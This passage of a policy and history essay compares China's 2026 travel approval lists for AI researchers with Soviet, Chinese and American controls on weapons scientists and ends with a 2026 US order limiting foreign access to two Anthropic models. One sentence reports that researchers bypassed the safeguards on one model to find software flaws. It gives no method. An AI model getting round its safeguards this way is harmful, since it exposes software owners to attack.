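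A headline is weak evidence that officials have used this law, and the newspaper may have meant the phrase loosely. The law imposes the duty on people whose posts involve handling secrets. Some engineers at Alibaba or DeepSeek may hold such posts, for instance if their employer does classified work for the government, and the state could also classify a method that a company developed on its own. But a list based on personal importance would include people whose work the state has never classified. The reported rule for spouses and children is even harder to explain by this law, because they do not hold the posts.

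The approval rule may also have no specific law behind it. Chinese employers in the state sector often require approval for private trips, but Song and Guan distinguish these internal procedures from an exit ban. An employee who travels without approval has generally committed an internal offence, and border officers can enforce a restriction only if a competent authority has formally imposed it and notified them. Song and Guan are discussing public officials and others in sensitive positions, but if the same distinction holds at private companies, an engineer on the list could board a plane without asking. The engineer would then face trouble at work and perhaps a formal exit ban after returning. Few would try it, so the authorities have little need to cite a law.

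The reported facts best fit an informal instruction backed by the threat of a ban under Article 12, with the State Secrets Law covering people who do classified work. No agency has explained the rule, so this is an inference. If it is right, people on the lists have weaker protection than people under a formal ban. Article 6 of the decree applies to anyone whom an authority has lawfully barred from leaving, including under the older law, but an agency that never answers an application can claim that it has not barred anyone.

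### Official purposes and the right to leave

The government has explained the decree but not the approval lists. The decree's official aims are to standardise border administration, protect travellers' lawful rights and safeguard "national sovereignty, security and development interests", according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). At a press briefing, officials from the justice and public security ministries and the immigration administration said they mainly wanted to close gaps in three areas. These areas, which Song and Guan list as the safety of Chinese travellers, the entry of foreigners and the regulation of intermediaries, do not include technology.

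Song and Guan write that the rules are not intended to tighten controls on people's movement. But the Shanghai government's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026) lists tighter controls on certain departures and arrivals among the regulation's aims. The consultancy Trivium, quoted by the Associated Press, took the technology clause as a sign of how serious China is about preventing the transfer of key technical knowledge.

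Many ordinary people feared that the decree was aimed at them. A Beijing resident told The Globe and Mail that the panic began only when social media filled with warnings about 15 September. A week before that date, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which polices online discussion, posted that the measures target people involved in illegal cross-border activity, not citizens with legitimate reasons to travel. This is a fair summary of Article 4, but people on the approval lists still need permission to travel even when their reasons are legitimate.

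The only stated purpose for the lists comes from Bloomberg's sources, who said that guarding against technology leaks was a key policy goal. They did not tie the rule to Manus. A reasonable argument for controlling trips in advance is that customs officers can seize a hard drive but can't inspect what an engineer remembers, and punishing someone after a leak doesn't undo it. By this reasoning, Decree 841 is a weak tool because it applies only after someone has broken a rule, while prior approval could prevent the conversation in which a leak would happen.

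The objection to these restrictions is that people have a right to leave their own country. China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 but has not ratified it, so its article on free movement does not fully bind China. The UN Human Rights Committee's tests of legality, necessity and proportionality are still a useful standard for judging the restrictions.

Decree 841 passes the test of legality, at least in form, because the government has published it and it names the conduct that can lead to a ban. A ban with no time limit and no stated reasons would be hard to justify as proportionate. The approval lists fail the legality test because a person cannot look up who may be listed, on what criteria, or how to get off the list. Officials do assess each person individually, but they reportedly assess how important the person is. The committee's standard would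 require them to assess whether a particular trip is dangerous, and even a researcher who is vital to the country may be travelling only for a holiday.

The need for the lists is also doubtful, because China already had a milder rule that required some AI engineers only to report their trips. The government has offered no public evidence that this rule failed, though it might argue that questioning people after they return is too late. The case for restricting families is weaker still, because if the purpose is to ensure that a researcher returns, the state is restricting the spouse and children for something the researcher might do.

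### Recruitment and early emigration

Bloomberg's May report warned that the restrictions could make it harder for Chinese AI companies to recruit and keep staff, and that engineers with global ambitions might have to choose between staying in China and leaving earlier in their careers. The September report repeated the second warning and added that the family rule would probably have a further chilling effect on the industry. The rule is too recent for there to be much evidence on whether these predictions are coming true.

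The prediction about early departure is somewhat plausible because officials list researchers only once they become important. A doctoral student who graduates in Beijing in 2027 will not be important enough to list, so she can move to Singapore or London without permission. If she joins DeepSeek instead and does well, an agency may list her a few years later, and after that perhaps her husband and children. The state may therefore lose some of the next group of researchers before identifying them, even though it can keep those it has already identified.

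Researchers who stay have a reason to look less important than they are. An engineer who wants to keep travelling might let a colleague be first author on a paper or present the results. This would make Chinese researchers harder for foreigners to identify, even if no official told anyone to hide. This is speculation for now, and ambitious engineers have a reason not to do it, because avoiding the ministry's attention this way would also make them less visible to future employers.

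The restrictions also make recruiting from abroad more expensive. Some of the Chinese graduates whom companies try to recruit in America may have partners or children with lives there. If they take a job in Hangzhou, there is now a small chance that the whole family will one day need permission to visit friends in California. A high salary may make up for that, especially for someone who planned to settle in China anyway.

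American visa restrictions and security reviews have also made it less certain that a Chinese engineer who wants to leave will find a place to go. ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), an extract from a report by the Singaporean broadcaster Channel NewsAsia, quotes an analyst named Li at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Li expects mobility to depend on status. Elite researchers, founders and executives may still have the connections and money to cross borders, while students, mid-career engineers and new entrepreneurs move less freely.

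Li's forecast seems to conflict with Bloomberg's reports that China restricts the elite in particular. Both could be right if China's approval lists hold back a small number of leading figures while visa rules and general uncertainty discourage a much larger number of junior ones. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li said, meaning the practical know-how that people pick up by working together and seldom write down. Chinese companies would lose some of the know-how their staff used to bring home from abroad, and foreigners would lose the same kind of knowledge about China.

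Nationality law strengthens the incentive to leave China permanently. Article 4 of the decree applies only to Chinese citizens. Song and Guan explain that China does not recognise dual nationality, and that a citizen who settles abroad and voluntarily acquires another nationality automatically loses the Chinese one. A researcher who emigrates young and naturalises would therefore be outside the technology clause, and would visit China under the rules for foreigners. Such a visit would still carry some risk, because Chinese law has separate grounds for stopping foreigners at the border. Xiao and Ji had moved themselves and their company to Singapore, but the authorities could still keep them in Beijing.

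## How the Soviet Union and China hid their weapons scientists

In the autumn of 1934 the Soviet government refused to let the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa leave after a visit home from abroad, as China did with the Manus founders in 2026. He had worked in Ernest Rutherford's laboratory at Cambridge since 1921 and had visited home several times without trouble. His wife went back to England, where their two sons were, and the family joined him later. The government gave him a new institute in Moscow and bought his Cambridge equipment for it. Kapitsa did not travel to the West again until 1965.

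The government wanted Kapitsa to do his research in Moscow, but it made little effort to hide it. In 1938 the British journal *Nature* published his finding that liquid helium flows almost without friction when it is cold enough. Other physicists therefore knew where he was and what he was working on, though they could no longer talk to him in Cambridge. After Stalin made the atomic project a priority in 1945, the government needed to hide the project's scientists as well as keep them in the country.

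### Closed cities

Between 1946 and 1957 the Soviet Union founded ten closed cities to develop and make nuclear weapons. No map showed them, and unclassified documents referred to each by the name of another town and a number. Sarov, where physicists designed warheads, was called Arzamas-16. According to Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, double fences enclosed 232 square kilometres there, and armed guards patrolled more fences around the laboratories inside. Outsiders could not stay overnight or pick mushrooms in a zone beyond the perimeter.

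New residents signed an agreement not to disclose the names of nearby rivers and lakes, because the names might help someone find the city. Censors read residents' letters, and the rules banned personal telephone calls to the outside world. At first, residents could leave only for work or, rarely, for medical treatment or a family emergency. The security director had to approve each trip in advance, even within the country, and officers checked how long it lasted.

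The rules loosened in the 1950s. By 1954 facility directors could let selected workers leave on holiday if the KGB agreed, though anyone who stayed inside the fence for the holiday received a bonus of half a month's salary. In 1957 all residents got passes that let them leave for a day whenever they liked. Bukharin points out that the Soviet Union already had a credible nuclear deterrent by then.

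The isolation extended to laborers who knew no physics but could have revealed where the reactors were. In late 1947, more than 20,000 prisoners were working at Ozersk, the closed city that made plutonium. The security service tried not to send prisoners there if they had less than three years left to serve. After the building work, it moved them to the remote Vorkuta camps and then, on release, to the far north or Central Asia. Officials first let some of them return to central Russia in 1955.

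Even a senior insider might have known too little to reveal much. Mikhail Gladyshev, who ran the plutonium purification shop at Ozersk, recalled packing plutonium paste into a box without knowing how much plutonium was in it. Later, as the plant's chief engineer, he still did not know its production targets. An interviewer could not have learned the size of the Soviet stockpile from him, even if he had answered every question honestly.

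### Foreign contacts and exit visas

Many scientists worked in Moscow and other open cities, where they might meet foreigners. The KGB found it easier to watch the foreigners than to watch every scientist. KGB historians cited by Bukharin believed that by the early 1950s Soviet security services had made it so hard to get agents into the country that Western intelligence agencies had to rely on diplomats, tourists and visitors to scientific meetings, who were few enough to follow.

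In 1961 surveillance of British and Canadian diplomats exposed Colonel Oleg Penkovsky, who had already given the West a great deal of information, some of it on nuclear matters. The screening also caught a technician named Malyshev, who worked at an installation of the ministry that ran the nuclear programme. The KGB's annual report for 1967 lists him among citizens who tried to pass secrets to foreigners.

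Soviet scientists needed clearance from party and security officials to attend a conference abroad. Anyone emigrating needed an exit visa, which the authorities could refuse because the applicant had once had access to secrets. The cyberneticist Alexander Lerner applied to leave for Israel in 1971. Officials refused on grounds of secrecy, and he did not leave until 1988. Some of what he knew in 1971 must have become worthless by then, but applicants had no reliable way to make officials reconsider whether an old secret still mattered.

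Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, lost his security clearance in 1968 after his essay on peace and intellectual freedom was published abroad. When he won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975, the authorities refused to let him collect it in Oslo because he knew state secrets. He went on meeting Western journalists in his Moscow flat until January 1980, when the government exiled him to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners. The 1975 refusal did little to protect the design of the bomb, if that was its purpose, because Sakharov could have described the design to a visitor in Moscow, though he chose not to discuss weapons secrets with anyone.

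### Wang Ganchang and Deng Jiaxian

China hid the identities of some of its weapons scientists, including Wang Ganchang, who was already well known abroad. He had studied in Berlin and later led the group that discovered a new antiparticle in 1959 at Dubna, an international research centre near Moscow. In 1961 he joined the Chinese nuclear weapons programme under the name Wang Jing and dropped out of public scientific life. He went back to using his own name in 1978.

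Deng Jiaxian earned a doctorate at Purdue University in 1950 and returned to China the same year. In 1958 he told his wife that he was moving to a new job and could not say where it was or what he would be doing. He went on to lead the theoretical design of China's first atomic bomb. Chinese newspapers first reported his work in June 1986, 28 years after he started it, and he died that July.

The fictional researcher Chen Yu was concealed in a similar way when her company took her name off its papers. This works less well on someone who is already famous. Foreign physicists who had read Wang's papers could notice that the papers had stopped, and weapons work was an obvious explanation. But they could not tell from his absence what kind of bomb he was working on or when it would be ready.

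Deng's role in the bomb project seems to have been better hidden in China than in the United States. The physicist Chen Ning Yang, a friend since their schooldays, wrote in a 1993 essay that after the 1964 test, American newspapers had repeatedly named Deng as a leader of the project. Yang, by then an American citizen, visited China in the summer of 1971, soon after Washington lifted its ban on travel there. He avoided asking where Deng worked, and Deng volunteered only that it was away from Beijing.

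Yang asked Deng, one of the main designers of China's bomb, about a rumour that Joan Hinton, an American physicist living in China, had helped to build it. Deng thought she had not but said he would check, which gave him time to consult his superiors. His answer reached Yang by letter at a dinner in Shanghai on 16 August. Deng wrote that no foreigner had taken part, apart from a little Soviet help before the end of 1959.

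### The American estimate of July 1949

American estimates of when each country would test its first bomb give a rough idea of what this secrecy achieved. On 1 July 1949 the CIA circulated an interagency committee's report on the Soviet project. A covering note from the State Department gave mid-1950 as the earliest feasible date for a Soviet bomb. The estimates from 1948 and 1949 that Burr (2009) collected for the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, nearly four years earlier.

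The CIA repeated the mid-1953 date on 20 September, three weeks after the test. By then an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska had collected radioactive dust from the explosion. President Truman announced the test on 23 September. The United States could detect the test from the dust without information from any Soviet scientist, but only after the explosion.

The July report missed the reactor that made the plutonium for the Soviet bomb. A reactor that makes plutonium from natural uranium needs a material to slow its neutrons, usually graphite or heavy water. The State Department's note reports definite proof of a large Soviet effort to produce heavy water, but "not even low grade rumors" of graphite pure enough for a reactor. The report did not rule out a graphite reactor, and the bomb's plutonium came from one near Chelyabinsk, as the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet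 Heavy Water Project* explains. The reactor stood at Ozersk and had been running since 10 June 1948, according to *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000). Thousands of people had lived and worked around it for a year without a rumour of it reaching the committee, probably partly because of the fences and censors at Ozersk.

But the analysts also disbelieved good evidence. Beginning in December 1946, a chemical engineer from a factory at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was making very pure calcium for the Soviet Union. Such calcium had no plausible use except in turning uranium ore into metal. By January the factory was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made three to five tons a year. Shipping papers later showed three railway cars of it leaving for the uranium plant at Elektrostal, near Moscow. The factory's monthly shipments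 could have produced up to 60 tons of uranium metal, according to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005).

The CIA's analysts did this calculation themselves and wrote in June 1947 that the calcium seemed to point to two large plutonium reactors. They dismissed the idea because pre-war geological surveys implied that the Soviet Union had too little uranium to run them. The surveys were out of date. By 1946 Soviet miners were working deposits in the Urals that the analysts had no direct evidence of. Oleynikov also calculates that the uranium seized in Germany in 1945 would alone have filled both the first experimental reactor and the one at Ozersk.

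The analysts made other mistakes that had nothing to do with Soviet secrecy about people. They based their timetable on the American wartime project, although the Soviets knew from the start that a bomb was possible. They also believed that spies in the American project had not helped the Soviets, but the first Soviet bomb followed the American design. And they gave the subject little attention. None of the roughly 80 estimates that the responsible CIA office wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb.

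It is therefore hard to say how much the isolation of Soviet scientists contributed to the error. An engineer from Ozersk who was free to travel could have quickly corrected the estimate, if anyone had believed the account. But the source at Bitterfeld was also well placed and accurate, and the analysts relied on geological evidence instead. A month after the test, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, Willard Machle, complained of an "almost total failure of conventional intelligence", referring to the uranium estimates.

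The size of the error isn't a good measure of secrecy either. In October 1946 the CIA first estimated, on very little evidence, that the Soviets might produce a bomb between 1950 and 1953. Over the next three years its analysts collected more information and moved towards the later end of that range, further from the actual date.

### What the German scientists knew

After the war the Soviet Union took German scientists and engineers, most of them by force, to work on its weapons projects. It failed to hide who they were. British intelligence reported in June 1945 that Nikolaus Riehl, an expert in making uranium metal, had left for the Soviet Union with six colleagues, according to the CIA's *On Soviet Nuclear Scent*.

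At first, Western agencies could find the scientists without much difficulty. In 1946 the Soviets brought a German physicist, Adolf Krebs, to Elektrostal for a job interview with Riehl, then let him go home to East Germany. Krebs promptly crossed into the Western zone of Berlin and described the plant. After four more physicists returned from interviews and turned up in the West, the Soviet police tightened security. They still allowed letters home, which Western agencies intercepted. Several members of Riehl's team used the same Moscow post office box, and in October 1946 Riehl sent his former secretary a letter with an Elektrostal postmark. Steury writes that the censored letters showed where people were but not how their research was going.

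The Soviet authorities expected that most of the Germans would eventually go home and that Western agencies would question them. The authorities grouped many of the Germans in special laboratories, such as those at Sukhumi on the Black Sea, and kept them away from direct work on weapons. At Obninsk, south-west of Moscow, Germans worked on liquid-metal cooling for reactors, but secrecy rules prevented them from learning the programme's results.

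Before releasing the German scientists, the Soviet authorities also made sure their knowledge was out of date. According to a CIA report based on interviews with returned scientists, the Soviets took all the Germans at Sukhumi off secret work in autumn 1952 and let them publish papers for the first time since their arrival. By the time the first group went home in March 1955, their knowledge of the secret isotope research was two and a half years old.

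The length of this "cooling off" varied. Bukharin gives a standard period of two years for the nuclear scientists. Mick, whose *Serving Two Dictators* covers German specialists in all fields, including rockets and aircraft, found that the leading ones had to stay one to five years after finishing their original projects because they knew too much about recent Soviet work. By then their ministries were keen to see them go, because housing and isolating them was expensive. *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957* (Burr, 2018) describes some who spent the time in routine factory jobs.

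Britain and the United States had meanwhile set up an operation called Dragon Return to secretly encourage scientists who had gone back to East Germany to defect and be interviewed. The interviews of 1954 and 1955 produced a series of CIA reports on the German contribution and on individual institutes. One describes how a group in the Urals separated radioactive elements from reactor waste, which arrived in steel canisters that sometimes leaked.

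Some of this information went out of date much faster than the rest. About 3,000 deported Germans returned between 1949 and 1958, according to a doctoral thesis, *Britain's exploitation of Occupied Germany for scientific and technical intelligence*. It lists the locations of atomic plants, laboratories and uranium deposits among the most important things they revealed, and describes their assessments of Soviet science as expert but out of date. After two years in a routine job, a scientist could still say where a plutonium plant was, because the plant could not be moved, but his account of what its designers would try next was much more likely to be obsolete.

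A scientist might keep a promise of secrecy even after the cooling-off period ended. Heinz Barwich, a physicist who had won a Stalin Prize for his work on uranium enrichment, returned to East Germany in 1955. Two years later he had dinner with American nuclear experts and a naval intelligence official at a conference in Amsterdam. When they asked about enrichment, he said that he had agreed with the Soviets to keep his knowledge secret, and they had to change the subject. His government let him travel, which allowed him to defect in September 1964 while attending another conference, in Geneva. His wife crossed into West Berlin at the same time on forged papers.

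### What photographs could not show

American spy planes photographed many of the sites that the Germans had identified. On 1 May 1960 Gary Powers flew a U-2 over the plutonium complex at Ozersk, shortly before a missile brought him down. His was the first plane over the complex in almost 15 years. (Bukharin mistakenly dates the flight to 1961.) Satellites followed, and by 1965 American intelligence had found every Soviet centre that produced plutonium or enriched uranium, as well as Sarov and the main warhead factories. It seems to have missed institutes and factories in cities such as Moscow and Novosibirsk that made non-nuclear parts for warheads, because they looked like any others.

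Uranium enrichment is hard to assess from outside the building. Natural uranium contains less than one per cent uranium-235, and a bomb needs a much higher concentration. Uranium gas can be enriched by pushing it through thousands of porous barriers, which takes vast amounts of electricity, or by spinning it in centrifuges, which takes far less. American analysts could use photographs and a study of the electric grid to estimate how much power the Soviet plants used. They could not estimate how much enriched uranium the plants produced, because they did not know how efficient the machines were.

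American analysts also failed to notice when the Soviets switched to centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Soviets opened a pilot centrifuge plant in the closed city of Novouralsk in 1957 and finished a full industrial plant there by 1964. In a July 1964 estimate, American analysts judged that significant production by centrifuge was unlikely.

The United States missed the Soviet switch to centrifuges even though it knew one of the men who had developed them. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, had run the experiments with a German group at Sukhumi and then in Leningrad. The Soviets kept him in Kiev for about two years before letting him go home in 1956. He soon patented a version of the machine, and American scientists raised money for him to repeat his experiments at the University of Virginia. Nikolai Sinev, the chief Soviet centrifuge designer of the 1950s, later accused him of plagiarism,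 but Oleynikov reports that Zippe had the consent of the Soviet representative to the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to Sinev, the Soviet authorities chose not to protest the patent because they wanted the West to keep thinking they used the older method.

Zippe could explain how the centrifuge worked but could not have known that the Soviet Union would build thousands of them. His stay in Kiev was only part of the reason, since even if he had gone straight home from Leningrad, he would have left about three years before the pilot plant opened. To follow the project further, the Americans needed someone still working on it, and those people were Soviet citizens in a closed city.

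### The American estimate of August 1964

American analysts had photographs of a Chinese test site but disagreed with what the photographs implied. The CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion*, dated 26 August 1964, gave the joint view of several agencies. Photographs from 6 to 9 August had convinced them that a remote facility at Lop Nor, in western China, was a nuclear test site. The photographs showed a 325-foot tower, part of a circular track nearly four miles across around it, and bunkers under construction. The site could be ready in about two months.

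They nevertheless concluded that China would probably not test a bomb until after the end of 1964, because they thought it lacked the fissile material for one. The only Chinese reactor they had found that could make plutonium was a small one at Baotou. They believed it had most likely started in early 1964, and that a bomb would take at least 18 months from then. China might have had a second reactor, since they had photographed only about half of the suitable places. They admitted that it was "incongruous" to prepare a test site with no bomb nearly ready, and explained this by pointing to the uneven progress of other Chinese projects.

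On 15 October the CIA's scientific intelligence office withdrew that judgment. *Estimated Imminence of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Chamberlain, 1964) reported that Lop Nor was essentially ready and that flights to the area had resumed in late September. A second look at Baotou also showed that its power supply had been in place by March 1963, so the reactor might have started earlier than the August estimate assumed. Chamberlain concluded that a test could come at any time. China exploded its first bomb the next day.

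The White House's *Statement by the President on Chinese Communist Detonation of Nuclear Devices* (1964) said the explosion came "as no surprise". That was fair by mid-October, since the Secretary of State had publicly warned on 29 September that a test was approaching, but the explosion was a surprise when judged against the August estimate.

Even the October memorandum was right about the date for the wrong reason. The analysts still expected a plutonium bomb, and they ruled out uranium because the enrichment plant at Lanzhou was "only partially complete". American analysis of the fallout soon showed that the Chinese bomb had used uranium-235. Lanzhou had begun producing weapon-grade uranium in January 1964. The plant looked unfinished from above, and the analysts took this to mean that it was not yet working.

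Deng, his colleagues and engineers at Lanzhou all knew which material the design was for. Any of them could have removed the main argument for a later date by naming the material. The secrecy around Chinese scientists protected a more specific fact than the isolation of Ozersk did in 1949, because the Americans do not seem to have had a source like the one at Bitterfeld, whose evidence pointed to the right conclusion. Burr (2014), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, says a lack of adequate sources hampered American intelligence on China for several years.

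Still, that lack had other causes too, and they may have mattered more than Wang's false name and Deng's anonymity. The United States had no embassy in Beijing and barred most Americans from going to China. Even if an American agency had known who Deng was and what he did, it would have had great difficulty getting anyone near him.

The analysts could also have done better with what they had. On their second look at Baotou, they found power lines that had been there for more than a year. In July 1963, *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 13–2–63* (1963) had predicted a first Chinese test in late 1964 or 1965 if the Chinese ran into a normal number of difficulties. That estimate also assumed a plutonium bomb. It came closer than the August 1964 estimate, even though analysts had another year of photographs by then.

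## Secrecy and foreign-contact rules in the United States

American physicists began withholding their work on nuclear fission before their government asked them to. In the spring of 1939, Leo Szilard and a few other foreign-born physicists in the United States tried to persuade colleagues in several countries to stop publishing on fission because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. Frédéric Joliot, France's leading nuclear physicist, refused, and most papers kept appearing for another year.

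In April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control what American journals published. Henry Smyth described its voluntary procedure in the official history of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* (1945). An editor who was unsure about a paper on uranium sent it to Breit, who usually circulated it to a small group of specialists and then told the editor whether to print it. The committee came too late to stop two Berkeley physicists from publishing the first step towards plutonium in June 1940, but Smyth judged the arrangement very successful.

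Secrecy about one measurement may have slowed the German nuclear project. Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use graphite. Fermi thought it absurd to hide the result but eventually agreed to do so. German physicists made their own measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

### What Flyorov noticed

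Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, helped discover in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, he searched foreign journals in a library in Voronezh for other physicists' responses and found none. According to the New York Review of Books' summary of the historian David Holloway's account, Flyorov noticed that American journals had no new papers on nuclear physics and concluded that there was a secret project. In April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. In fuller versions of the story, the leading fission researchers were missing from the journals altogether, so they had not just moved on to another subject.

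Flyorov was well placed to notice because he knew how busy the field had been and had just made a discovery that should have prompted debate. But the journals were also thin for other reasons. Most American physicists had gone into war work, much of it on radar, and Smyth says this soon left Breit's committee with almost nothing to review. The censorship was also public. TIME reported that two national scientific bodies had announced it, and that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one. Flyorov could infer from all this that somebody took fission seriously, but not how to build a bomb or how far the Americans had got.

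Moscow had received a warning before his letter. In the autumn of 1941, Soviet spies in Britain obtained a secret British report that judged a uranium bomb feasible. It is unclear whether the letter alone would have achieved much. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, the authorities recalled Flyorov from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western project.

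### Fuchs and Hall at Los Alamos

By 1943 the US Army was running the bomb project, known as the Manhattan Project, and was hiding people as well as results. At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, Fermi went by the name Henry Farmer and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr went by Nicholas Baker. Residents shared one post office box in Santa Fe, and censors read their letters. Early rules forbade them to visit relatives or travel more than 100 miles away. Anyone who ran into a friend outside Los Alamos had to report the meeting in detail, even if the friend was American.

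On 2 June 1945, Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, drove only about 35 miles to Santa Fe to give a Soviet intelligence courier a description of the plutonium bomb. The courier, Harry Gold, had come from the east coast.

Theodore Hall, an American physicist at Los Alamos, turned 19 in October 1944 and used his leave that month to look for Soviet contacts in New York. He gave one of them a report on the laboratory that named its most important scientists, which largely defeated the purpose of using aliases to hide their identities. He later passed details of the bomb's design to couriers in New Mexico.

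Travel limits could have stopped the two men only by keeping them inside the fence all the time, as the Soviet Union nearly did with the first residents of Ozersk. It also mattered that the couriers could travel around America more or less freely, whereas a Western courier could not have taken a train to Ozersk and waited for a physicist to come out. The American rules may still have prevented leaks by people who had no wish to spy but talked too much, since they had fewer chances to talk in front of strangers, but there is no way to count those leaks.

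American codebreakers exposed both men after the war by reading old Soviet cables. Fuchs confessed in January 1950 and went to prison in Britain. Hall admitted nothing when the FBI questioned him in 1951, and the government never charged him.

### Qian Xuesen

In June 1950, five months after Fuchs confessed, the US government withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) who had helped found its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The FBI suspected that he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, which he denied. Without the clearance he could not do much of his work, and he prepared to go back to China.

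In August customs officers seized his papers and immigration officials ordered him not to leave. They detained him for about two weeks in September. The government then tried to deport him as a communist while also forbidding him to leave because of what he knew. For five years he could not travel outside Los Angeles County without permission.

Like Kapitsa in Moscow, Qian could still publish, and his textbook *Engineering Cybernetics* came out in 1954. The delay worked much like the Soviet cooling-off period for German scientists. In August 1955, after China had released eleven captured American airmen and begun talks with the United States in Geneva, the US government told him he was free to leave. He sailed in September.

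The next year Qian took charge of China's new missile research academy. In October 1966 China fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead across its own territory. Any American secrets he remembered from 1950 were 16 years old by then. He was useful to China mainly because he could plan a missile programme and train people to carry it out, and he could still do both after five years of waiting in California. China also had Soviet help and other able engineers, so it is hard to say how much longer the missiles would have taken without him. Dan Kimball, who had been under secretary of the Navy in 1950, later called the treatment of Qian the stupidest thing the country ever did.

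Officials revoked Qian Xuesen's security clearance, which gave him a reason to leave the country, and then had to stop him from going. They could have avoided the problem by letting him keep working, but few of them would have wanted to vouch for him in 1950, the year Klaus Fuchs confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. US immigration regulations still contain the power they used, which forbids foreigners to leave if an enemy might use their scientific knowledge against the country's defences.

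### What a security clearance requires

Today the main American control on scientists' travel comes with a security clearance. Security Executive Agent Directive 3 (2017), issued by the Director of National Intelligence in that role, requires cleared people to submit an itinerary for any private trip abroad and, with some exceptions, to get approval before they go. Their agency may refuse if the trip poses an unacceptable risk. Chinese agencies reportedly also require some AI researchers to get prior approval.

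The directive also requires cleared people to report any unofficial contact with a foreign intelligence service, and any continuing relationship with a foreigner that involves affection or personal obligation. They must also report exchanging personal information with a foreigner, but not a casual chat in a public place. Those with access to top-secret material must disclose foreign bank accounts, marriages and any foreign flatmate who stays longer than 30 days. The travel form includes questions about unplanned contacts with foreign companies and citizens. Chinese officials similarly asked AI executives in 2025 whom they had met.

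Someone who ignores the rules can lose their clearance, and probably their job with it. But the directive doesn't let anyone hold a person's passport or stop them at the airport. People can also avoid the travel rule by giving up their clearance, though they must still keep secret what they have learned.

The rule also applies at private companies, because it covers contractors, consultants and holders of government grants. *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting*, a page from DCSA, the Pentagon agency that oversees cleared contractors, reports over a million cleared employees in industry, at 12,000 facilities. Filing their trips one by one was such a burden that the Defense Department gave its contractors extra time to start. DCSA's *SEAD3 Reporting Desktop Aid for Cleared Industry* set the deadline at 24 August 2022.

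At an AI company, the directive therefore covers an engineer who has a clearance for a classified Pentagon project, but not an uncleared colleague who designs training methods for a commercial model, even if the colleague is of much more interest to a rival state. The number of cleared people working at the leading AI companies is not public.

The number may be rising, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form security partnerships with AI companies. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* notes that these partnerships may include help with vetting staff. Vetting does not confer a clearance, however, and the government normally clears only citizens, which excludes many leading researchers. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were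 foreign-born or foreign-educated, although some of them will have become citizens.

AI companies also have their own controls. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees. Meta bars most of its staff from the building where its most advanced AI team works. These measures limit access to the research, and Constantin does not mention any limits on researchers' holiday travel.

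### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

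The government was worried about hacking. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5 and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and that only the most skilled human experts can match it at finding and exploiting such flaws.

Export controls apply to foreign employees through the "deemed export" rule, which has covered chip makers and aerospace firms for decades. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the same office, the law treats this as an export to the colleague's home country. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had begun treating the use of a model over the internet as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009,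 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not one.

It was unclear which employees the order covered. Mayer Brown describes it as applying to any "foreign person", a term that export rules define to exclude permanent residents. Anthropic referred to foreign nationals, a term that would normally include them. Because the government did not publish the order, a Canadian researcher with a green card could not check whether it applied to them.

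Worry among foreign researchers is better documented than lasting harm to them. Those at Anthropic lost access to the company's two newest models for two weeks. NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*, relaying the New York Times, reports that managers' explanations changed several times and that one employee asked in a message whether anyone knew what to believe. According to The State of AI, a website summarising a report in The Information, foreign-born engineers at other companies were the most worried. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, warned that a general rule of this kind might make it illegal to develop the most advanced models, because so many foreigners work on them. None of these accounts names a researcher who resigned or turned down a job because of the order.

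The engineers elsewhere had some reason to worry. According to Just Security, The Information also reported that officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees at all American AI companies from the most advanced models. Only industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order in early June.

### Objections and settlement

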